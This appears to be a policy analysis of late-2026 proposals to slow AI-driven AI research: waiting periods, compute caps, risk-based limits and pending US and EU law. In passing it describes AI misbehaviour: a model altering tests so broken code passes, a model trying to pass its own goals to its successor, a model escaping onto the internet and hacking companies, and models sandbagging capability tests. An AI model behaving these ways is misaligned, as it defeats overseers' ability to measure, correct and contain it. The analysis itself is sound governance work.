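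The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or easy to exploit. An exemption for safety training data would be especially easy to exploit, because examples that show a model how to think carefully about dangerous requests also teach it to think carefully about other things. A narrower exemption could let the new model search for failures in its successor, while an older and better understood model writes the examples that correct them.

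## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

A waiting period bars a new model from helping to build its successor for a fixed time after its own training ends. It covers every kind of help, including coding and advice, whereas a limit on training data covers only one. During the waiting period, the company does its capabilities research with people and older models.

Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period on 30 November 2026, as one of five principles for US legislation, and announced a shorter waiting period at Anthropic. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

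### The versions of the rule

| Version | Which new models must wait | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial (November 2026) | Those that advance the frontier | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law (November 2026) | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could extend it |
| AI Futures Project's lag (August 2026) | All models used for AI research | Nine months |
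| Capability freeze (August 2026) | Those above a fixed level of ability | Until someone changes the rule |

Under a lag, the models that researchers may use keep improving but stay some time behind the frontier. Under a freeze, those models stop improving once they reach a fixed level of ability, so new models no longer speed up research. The AI Futures Project thinks one country could adopt a freeze on its own only if that level were fairly high. A freeze also needs a reliable test of ability, which a company could try to get around by training its models to underperform.

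### What Anthropic's trial forbids

Anthropic's rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model applies only to capabilities research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they may still use the model for safety and security work. As worded, the rule does not stop Anthropic from selling the model during the wait. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the wait could get longer.

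The rule sets no penalty. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check compliance, but they would first have to establish when training ended. Developers save working versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a nearly finished checkpoint could already be helping researchers weeks before training ends. Read literally, the rule covers only the two weeks after training. Anthropic probably doesn't intend to exclude the earlier weeks, but an evaluator would need the rule to include them explicitly.

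A waiting period may also add less delay than its length suggests. If staff normally spend ten days testing a new model before researchers get it, a 14-day rule adds only four days.

### How a wait lengthens the loop

Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of models with help from the one before. If every new model has to wait three months before doing AI research, and all work stops in the meantime, each generation takes nine months instead of six.

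But work would continue with the old model during the wait. Suppose that building the successor would take nine months with the old model and six with the new one, which makes research go 1.5 times as fast. During a three-month wait, the company completes a third of the work with the old model. It then does the rest in four months with the new one. The loop takes seven months instead of six, so the three-month wait delays the successor by one month.

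If the wait is *w* months and research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old, the loop lengthens by

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

This holds as long as the company doesn't finish the successor before the wait ends. The wait delays research more when each model is a bigger improvement. If research went three times as fast with the new model, a three-month wait would delay it by two months.

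The table shows what happens when generations get shorter while the wait stays at three months and each new model still makes research 1.5 times as fast.

| Time per generation without a wait | With a wait, if all work stops | With a wait, if older models continue the work | Increase if older models continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 7 months | 17% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | 33% |
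| 1 month | 4 months | 1.9 months | 88% |

Each wait takes about a month, which matters more when generations are shorter. In the last row, the company finishes each model's successor before that model's wait is over, so no model helps with its immediate successor. Researchers have to use models one or two generations behind the newest.

The AI Futures Project counts it as an advantage that the rule has its largest effect when self-improvement is fastest and most dangerous. People who doubt rapid self-improvement will happen might also accept the rule, because they would expect it to make little difference.

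### What the forecasts show

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much a waiting period would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
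|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. He calls this generous, and Amodei's law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All the estimates are medians of wide ranges. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is weak support for either.

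Gould and Bostock say the delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. That is consistent with the calculation above. If a 60-day wait delayed progress by 20 days per generation, the total delay would reach 126 days after about six generations.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposed wait would not provide the extra year or two of study he hopes for. In their results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 times the length of the wait, but a 60-day wait delays it by only 2.1 times. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of almost six months. The AI Futures Project's nine months looks less extreme by comparison, and Amodei's law would at least let an agency lengthen the wait substantially.

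### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

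Six weeks is three times as long as the 14-day wait, but Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. By January, the company will have had six more weeks to improve its methods, so it should get a better model than a November run would have produced. Lifland had warned in an earlier post that if a company delays training but not research, it accumulates unused improvements. These could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, or China could steal them in the meantime.

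A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, or whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but an embedded evaluator could compare the January date with the company's earlier plans.

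The postponement could be worthwhile even if it barely affects speed, since its stated purpose is to have better security and alignment in place before training starts. Parekh reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had also left the main capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards work, and that over 100 more were moving. These moves directly reduce the labour available for capabilities research, and may slow it more than the postponement does.

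### When a model counts as new

A rule for models with "significantly greater capabilities" is easy to apply when a company trains one large model every six months, but harder when it improves a model continuously. Suppose the rule covers any model at least 10% better than the one before, and a company produces a checkpoint each week that is 3% better than the last. No checkpoint would have to wait, even though after a year the model would be more than four times as good on whatever scale the law used.

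annawang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait. The fourth weekly checkpoint would then be almost 13% better than that model, and the rule would cover the whole model family. Nobody could use a checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer had filed its hash with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. With weekly filings and a 30-day wait, researchers would always have a version about a month old, and would get a newer one every week.

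The proposal also exempts models below a minimum level of capability, and penalises a developer that wrongly says its model isn't covered. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. annawang considered and rejected stopping developers from training the next checkpoint during the wait, because they would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused improvements in method would build up.

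A hash identifies only a model's weights. A company can make a model much more capable without changing its weights by giving it better tools, a longer memory or more time to work, or by running many copies as a team. None of these changes would restart the waiting period, so a model that has already completed it could become considerably better at research. The rule could treat major changes to the surrounding software as a new model, but it would then need a definition of "major".

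### Separating capabilities research from safety work

annawang's version avoids some disputes about purpose. An auditor only has to establish whether anyone used the model for something other than safety testing. The cost is that the company's lawyers and accountants would have to wait for the new model too.

Anthropic's rule requires an evaluator to judge the work's purpose. Suppose that during the 14 days a safety researcher asks the new model to make a monitoring system cheaper to run. The model does so by speeding up the software that runs all the company's models, which also makes reinforcement learning faster. The rule restricts research "aimed at" improving future models, so it seems to allow this work. Dean and Larsen, who propose a cap on computing power instead, would count it as capabilities work because it has some effect on capabilities. Their test is harder to evade, but it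 would also count much useful safety research as capabilities work.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to involve both safety and capabilities. One of its suggestions is to exempt only safety research that the company makes public. A company would then have less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors would get the results too.

An exemption for safety work gives safety researchers a head start with the best model, but two weeks may be too short to learn much. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as ones that appear only in large groups of agents, on long tasks or when a model has memory. This is one reason to lengthen the wait as models improve.

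### Whether older models are good enough

A wait has little effect if the older models are almost as useful as the newest one. Suppose the newest model has a time horizon of 27 hours and horizons double smoothly every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November. The best permitted model would then manage tasks of about 25 hours under a 14-day wait, 18 hours under a 60-day wait, 15 hours under a 90-day wait and 5 hours under a nine-month wait. Researchers would hardly notice the 14-day wait, but the nine-month wait would force them to change how they work. After a sudden jump in ability, even a short wait would hold researchers back more.

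Research also depends on computing power, which a waiting period doesn't restrict. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. With these exponents, if using an older model reduced researchers' effective labour by 20%, progress would slow by only about 12% (0.8^0.55 ≈ 0.88).

Tadepalli argues that once AI had made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under half, which favours limits on computing power. But if that is why Anthropic added chips, AI indirectly caused some of the growth in computing power too. A long waiting period might therefore reduce the incentive to buy more chips, though a 14-day one probably would not.

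Some versions of a waiting period would let researchers use certain new models immediately. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag as limiting researchers to either models of a minimum age or models no more capable than the company's best model was that long ago. Under the second definition, but not the first, a company could train a small new model that matched its old one at a tenth of the running cost, and immediately run ten times as many copies for the same money.

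### Releasing a model before using it internally

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. A nine-month wait before using it for AI research would probably lead them to release it first, because they would want to earn money from it during the wait. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond, since outsiders would see what a model could do before it had sped up work on the next one. It would also partly address Jeremy Howard's complaint that leading laboratories reserve their best models for their own research.

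However, a company that couldn't use its new model internally would have more reason to release it quickly, perhaps before its safeguards against misuse were ready. Competitors could also use the released model for their own research. If two companies released models on the same day, each could avoid the wait by using the other's. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish lags that cover only internal use from "uniform" lags, which also cover external use.

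Lifland argues that auditors would have to account for all of a company's computing power to enforce any such waiting period, since the company could otherwise run the restricted model on chips they didn't know about. They would also have to check that a model supposedly serving customers wasn't doing AI research whose results got back to the company.

Researchers at Anthropic can use a new model for capabilities research after 14 days, even while the company's pause on general releases continues. Customers may have to wait much longer.

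### The case for blocking internal deployment

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, favours blocking internal deployment over moving computing power away from capabilities research. According to elifland and romeo, he mostly discusses this as part of a system based on risk assessments. Under such a system, a company could not use a model internally if assessors considered it too risky, and might have to wait until they changed their minds.

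The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to give its successor the model's own goals instead of those the developers intended. Slowing down would probably help, but it would be better to stop using that model until there were good safeguards. If the company only reduced the computing power for research, the same model could keep working with fewer chips. Stopping a particular model requires someone to judge it unsafe, however, and the company may contest the decision. A fixed wait requires no such judgement, but it treats safe and dangerous models alike and ends on schedule even if testers have found something alarming.

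elifland and romeo consider a cap on computing power about as good as a lag, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If politics were no obstacle, elifland and romeo would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits. The AI Futures Project likewise expects a lag to allow faster progress than limits on computing power at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. Extra time is probably worth more at the higher levels, where the risks are greater and models can contribute more to safety research.

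### Too short or too costly

Häggström objects both to the 14-day wait and to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer one unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do, and should preferably stop altogether. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement with China.

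Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He calls even the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With leads that small, a company that adopted the 60- to 90-day wait alone could lose most of its lead, since Lifland's model puts the resulting delay at about two months by the time AI research is fully automated. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. This difference is a reasonable argument for requiring the longer wait by law, but it also means that the voluntary version is short enough to have little effect. Investors did not seem worried, as Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though the company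 announced several other measures at the same time.

A US law requiring a waiting period would keep American companies that wait from being at a disadvantage to each other, but not to Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by roughly four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, because much of China's progress comes from copying their models and methods. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than that.

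Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a different reason for thinking the United States could tolerate a slowdown. The country has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI improves, a country can use such an advantage to run more automated researchers and more experiments, so a few months' lead in research matters less. Parrack notes that the argument could fail, for instance if China pooled its chips and American companies could not, or if export controls on chips broke down. During a waiting period, the American advantage would also shrink somewhat, because companies would have to run their automated researchers on older models.

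## Caps on the computing power used for capabilities research

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal would let a company use only a set share of its computing power for capabilities research, whether people or AI agents did the work. The rest would go to customers, safeguards and safety research. A waiting period, by contrast, leaves a company free to run older models on as many chips as it can buy.

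The cap covers all of this research because a limit on training runs alone would miss most of it. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of the computing power used to train a model. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* explains that developers now rely heavily on later stages of training and on synthetic data. A June 2026 essay, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, says that final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research computing, based on an estimate for one company in one year. Much of the remainder goes into experiments to find better methods.

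### From a log of every job to a published share

Dean and Larsen's proposal starts with a database in which each company would record everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would include who ran the job, on what kind of chip, and when. For a research job, the company would also record the code, the datasets, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. An auditor could then trace an experiment back through several agents to the engineer who asked for it. When a model answers a request, the company would record which model it was, how much text it processed, and whether the output feeds into training.

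Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip may equal several on an old one. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle, including spare machines and new ones that staff have not yet switched on.

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates and an estimate of its error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, weighted toward larger projects. An outside auditor checks the disclosure, and the company reports any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

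None of this slows research until somebody sets a cap. The example below shows one company's computing power before and after it moves most of what it uses for capabilities research elsewhere.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
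| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Training on customers' conversations improves future models, so the first two rows both count towards the cap. The total falls from 66% to 20%. The 15% cap that Dean and Larsen use in their forecast would be a 4.4-fold cut from 66%.

Because the cap is a percentage, the permitted amount grows with the company. If a company tripled its computing power every year, a 15% cap would allow as much capabilities research after about 16 months as the company did before the cap, though still far less than it could have done without one. The extra customers also bring in money, which the company can spend on more chips, so the cap may itself be partly responsible for the rise in the permitted amount. A regulator could prevent this rise by lowering the percentage over time or by limiting the absolute amount.

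### What counts as capabilities research

The scheme depends on how reviewers classify jobs. Under Dean and Larsen's test, a job counts as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities. They admit they cannot give a crisp definition, but say that exactly where the line falls matters little as long as companies can't use the permitted work to make large capability gains.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition: restricting the work it covers must slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown must persist even if companies rename or adjust what they do, and experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given job. They note that a definition covering everything an AI company does would pass all three, but they prefer a narrower one so that companies can spend the remaining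 computing power on safety and people outside the companies keep access to the models. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research through.

Suppose a safety team trains a model to stop cheating on programming exercises. The old model sometimes altered the tests so that broken code would pass. The new one fixes the code, which makes it more honest and a better programmer. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, all the computing power used for this training counts as capabilities research. That is probably right for a cap meant to limit how fast capabilities improve, but the safety team now has to compete with the capabilities teams for the same 15%, and a company in a hurry might cut the safety team's share first.

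A second case is a finance department that uses AI agents to prepare the company's accounts. The June essay lists internal finance as an edge case. Its principle is to count computing that the company controls if the output benefits research in some way. Preparing accounts does not benefit research, although the same agents might help decide which chips to buy for the next training run. Westover and Sheffield answer more practically that jobs using very little computing power hardly matter. The finance department's use would therefore be worth disputing only if its share of the chips became suspiciously large.

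Testing a new model before release is harder to classify. Thousands of test runs might show whether the model can break into computer networks, which is plainly safety work. They also show the company's researchers where the model fails, which can help them improve it. If every positive effect on capabilities counts, most testing falls under the cap, and the company has a reason to test less. Dean and Larsen's own category of non-capabilities research is more lenient, since it allows "minimal" effects on capabilities. Testing could perhaps qualify if the company kept detailed results from the people who train its models, but those people would then find it harder to fix dangerous behaviour.

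Westover and Sheffield would drop their exemptions for narrowly defined safety work and product development if the exemptions proved too hard to apply. Without them, the cap would be easier to enforce but would do less to support safety research. Supporting that research is one of their two reasons for not counting all computing power toward the cap.

### How far auditors could trust the figures

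Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a real slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain by misreporting. With additional checks, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has built yet. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, a company with a 15% cap could reach 15.9%, but if it is 6% of all the company's computing power, the company could reach 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

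According to Lifland, auditors have to check two separate things: that the computing power they can see is used as the company says, and that there is none they can't see. A company might fail the first check by labelling capabilities research as something else, and the second by using chips the auditors don't know about, including another firm's. Executives might lie, or staff might deceive the executives. Teams can also misreport their work without explicitly lying, if they gradually learn which descriptions keep it outside the cap.

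The random sample gives some protection against mislabelling. If a tenth of the computing power in the non-capabilities projects really went to capabilities research, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects was mislabelled (1 − 0.9^30). In the example, that tenth is about 1% of the company's chips. But the sample helps only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description, and it does not cover research that the company reported as customer use.

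As another check, the June essay suggests subtracting customer use from all the computing power a company owns, which gives a rough upper limit on how much goes to research. It also suggests a separate cap on individual training runs, because one enormous run would be harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. It warns that a company might split into several legal entities to get several allowances, so the rules would have to treat related firms as one.

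Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then move them to financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is less confident. He thinks limits on inputs such as computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also "fairly easy to game".

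The disclosures could be useful even if no cap follows. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown would require them, including one based on a waiting period or a ban on large training runs. They would also provide the breakdown of computing power that Anthropic withdrew from METR's assessment.

### What less computing power does to the pace

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay. They do not think a year is likely to be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use the year to put a more durable arrangement in place.

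In simulations of a larger cut using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a company with a tenth of the computing power for experiments, AI researchers and training would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

Over time, a cap slows progress by less than it cuts computing power, because better methods make up for some of the missing chips. If a company can do only a tenth as much training, its models at first improve at a tenth of the former rate. As its researchers find better methods, each unit of training improves the models more, and the rate partly recovers. It doesn't recover fully because the researchers also have fewer chips for experiments, so they find new methods more slowly.

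Two quantities determine where the rate settles. Let *e* describe how much research depends on computing power, so that ten times less computing means 10^*e* times less research output. Let *d* describe how quickly discoveries get harder, so that each doubling of software efficiency makes the next equal percentage gain 2^*d* times harder. A tenfold cut then slows progress by a factor of

10^((*e* + *d*) / (1 + *d*))

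| How much research depends on computing (*e*) | Slowdown if discoveries get harder slowly (*d* = 0.5) | Moderately (*d* = 1) | Quickly (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 times | 4.0 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.45 | 4.3 times | 5.3 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.6 | 5.4 times | 6.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.9 | 8.6 times | 8.9 times | 9.3 times |

A cap has much less effect if research hardly needs experiments, particularly when easy discoveries are still plentiful. The simulations' value for how much research depends on experiments came from a poll of AI researchers, which is weak evidence for such an important number. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today.

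A 4.4-fold cut, from 66% to 15%, would slow progress about threefold under the assumptions behind the sixfold estimate. This is only a rough guide to the cap's effect, because the simulations compare two companies that both stop adding chips, while a real company would keep buying them. The simulations also cut computing power equally for experiments, AI researchers and training. A real company would protect whichever it valued most, so it would probably slow down less. But the simulations also treat progress as one continuous training run, and having fewer chips would slow a company more if it had to start from scratch to use a new design.

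A cap also has more effect as AI takes over the research, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to work. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, a 4.4-fold cut in computing power would reduce research output by a factor of about 1.9 if people did all the work, since it would reduce only the experiments. If AI did all the work, the cut would reduce labour too, and output would fall by a factor of 4.4. The simulations show the same pattern. A tenfold cut made two years before AI could fully automate coding slowed progress about fivefold instead of sixfold.

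*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a stronger assumption, that experiments are the only input that matters for finding better algorithms. In their model, if computing power grows half as fast, METR's time horizons also grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows towards 2030, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Horizons have grown much faster since, so these dates are outdated, but the reasoning is still relevant to a cap.

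To test their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. This supports their claim about the gains from extra training, but it provides little evidence on whether experiments limit the search for algorithms, the assumption a research cap most depends on. They also acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, which Dean and Larsen want to delay.

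Another objection is that a cap would push companies to find more efficient methods. Companies with plenty of chips can ignore efficient methods that are hard to find, but under a cap those methods would be more valuable, and researchers would look for them. If the methods also worked at larger scale, a company could apply them to far more computing power once the cap ended, and its models might improve very suddenly. The gain from searching harder may be modest, because some efficient methods don't scale and companies already have strong reasons to save computing power. Still, the possibility of sudden improvement makes a cap that ends all at once riskier than one that a regulator lifts gradually.

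The June essay therefore argues that timing matters as much as length, and that the extra time should come when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn about the danger from them but not yet dangerous themselves. A short slowdown before then might only postpone that period, or shorten it if the company catches up quickly afterwards. On this argument, Dean and Larsen's year would be more useful if it overlapped with the automation of research than if it ended beforehand.

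### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project had proposed a different version in August. The government would limit capabilities research indirectly, by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they make public. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would add as much to capabilities as another 5%, so the requirements would have roughly the effect of a 10% cap. They would also leave little room for idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of the chips are idle, which is more than the remaining 5%, so a regulator would have to exclude idle chips from the total.

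The 25% minimum would avoid the argument over what counts as safety research, because auditors would check whether the company had published the code and results and would not need to judge their purpose. Competitors would share the benefit of any disguised capabilities work, as they would if a waiting period exempted published safety research.

But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best code out of the safety experiments, and researchers may then learn little about its real models from the results. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% minimum, low enough to be harmless if companies misused all of it, and exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors could approve further redactions but would have to ensure that any capability gains became public. If the arrangement produced useful safety work, the government would raise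 the minimum to 25%.

For an emergency, the group suggests a much simpler rule that would require companies to use all their computing power for outside customers. This would amount to a pause, since no chips would be left for training. It would not stop people from making existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile training data beforehand.

### Tying the pace to risk instead

A percentage cap applies regardless of how safe a company's research is, so a company that monitors every agent gets the same 15% as one that monitors none. The cap may even discourage caution, because if a safer training method needs ten times as much computing power as a riskier one, a capped company has more reason to choose the riskier one.

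For this reason, the AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance of catastrophe from each company's planned work over a coming period, and the government would combine their estimates and set a maximum. Companies would then benefit from using safer methods, even costly ones, and could move faster whenever they had a strong safety case. Limiting capabilities research to a fixed share of computing power, by contrast, adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

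The AI Futures Project gives a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month as an example of a maximum. Three companies at that level would together run a risk of about 42% over 18 months. If the period lasted 30 months instead, the permitted total would rise to about 60%, so a monthly limit does not by itself limit the total risk. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the figure because it thinks the United States could not get the risk much lower acting alone.

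In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the group's own blog, Westover (2026) objects that such a system would act too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. A safety case for using a model also misses dangers that don't come from using it, such as thieves stealing a company's new algorithms and building something dangerous with them.

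Westover also objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement, companies would press them to approve, and dangerous work would probably continue with official approval. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It also worries that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a percentage cap that applies to every company.

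The record so far supports Westover on measurement. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly, even with access to internal data. A monthly chance of catastrophe is much harder to estimate, and there are no past catastrophes to check the estimates against. Outside reviewers spent three months on a single Google DeepMind safety case, which is too slow for a limit that assessors must apply every month. The share of computing power used for capabilities research is a poor measure of danger, but auditors could begin collecting it now.

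Several proposals combine the two approaches:

- The think tank IFP would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. Companies would move computing power and staff away from that research only after crossing a threshold.
- Leicht would use input limits, safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress in sequence.
- Amodei's principles for legislation, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them, begin with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, followed by a speed limit.
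- The June essay would cap research computing, tax it progressively below the cap, and raise the cap for companies with approved safety cases.

IFP's version avoids slowing harmless research, but it takes effect only at a threshold that has to be reliable, so it has much the same problem as the companies' own policies. The June essay's version is better suited to poor risk assessment because the cap applies from the start and a company has to earn each increase. If assessors wrongly approve a safety case, they might raise a company's allowance from 15% to 20%, which would do less damage than if their approval were the only limit on the company.

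## Proposed laws and international agreements

No law in force in the United States or the European Union limits how much AI may contribute to AI research. California and the EU require large developers to manage certain risks and report on them, and New York will do the same from January 2027. In December 2026, legislators in Washington and Sacramento proposed limits, including a computing cap and a waiting period.

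### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York's amended RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

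According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific to automated research, such as how often people review an AI system's work. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model had got onto the open internet and hacked other companies.

The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk also fit self-improvement badly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws define it as death, serious injury or damage from a single incident. A research loop that doubles the pace of progress does not by itself cause such harm, so a company could comply without treating acceleration as a risk, as long as it covered the specific disasters that acceleration might lead to.

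SB 53 may still give some voluntary thresholds legal force, because a company that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI's framework included its promise to halt development at the Critical level, California could sue the company for breaking it. But a company decides what its framework contains, and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons for it. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so its threshold for AI-accelerated progress may not be enforceable.

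### The European research exemption

The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "training other models". The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, lists the abilities to self-improve and to automate research as possible sources of systemic risk. A company that signs has to assess such risks and reduce them to a level it can justify as acceptable. This could lead it to restrict a model's research, but the code doesn't set a limit on how much research a model may do.

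Lawyers disagree about how much of a company's internal work the Act covers. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. On a broad reading, this exemption covers an unreleased model that runs experiments in its developer's data centre, and the company has no duties under the Act until it releases something.

Several arguments support a narrower reading. The exemption covers research on a model, which is arguably different from research by the model on its successor. The preamble excuses purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, and a company might struggle to show that a model building its next product is inessential. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its large pre-training run, long before any sale. The exemption also excludes testing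 in real-world conditions, so a company could hardly rely on it once an agent had left its test environment and entered somebody else's computers.

The narrower reading would give the Commission earlier information and a reason to demand safeguards, but it would not cap the speed of a company's research or the share of it that AI may do.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The proposals differ greatly in how they would affect a model that is helping to train its successor.

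| Proposal | Who would test or verify | What a regulator could do about such a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Test it before internal use; limit growth in capabilities or inputs; require human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse to approve the model or its successor for release |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block it if it is dangerous, but without binding federal safety standards |

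Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses AI systems' contributions to training more capable AI. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and a draft in early December. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as computing power, and to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

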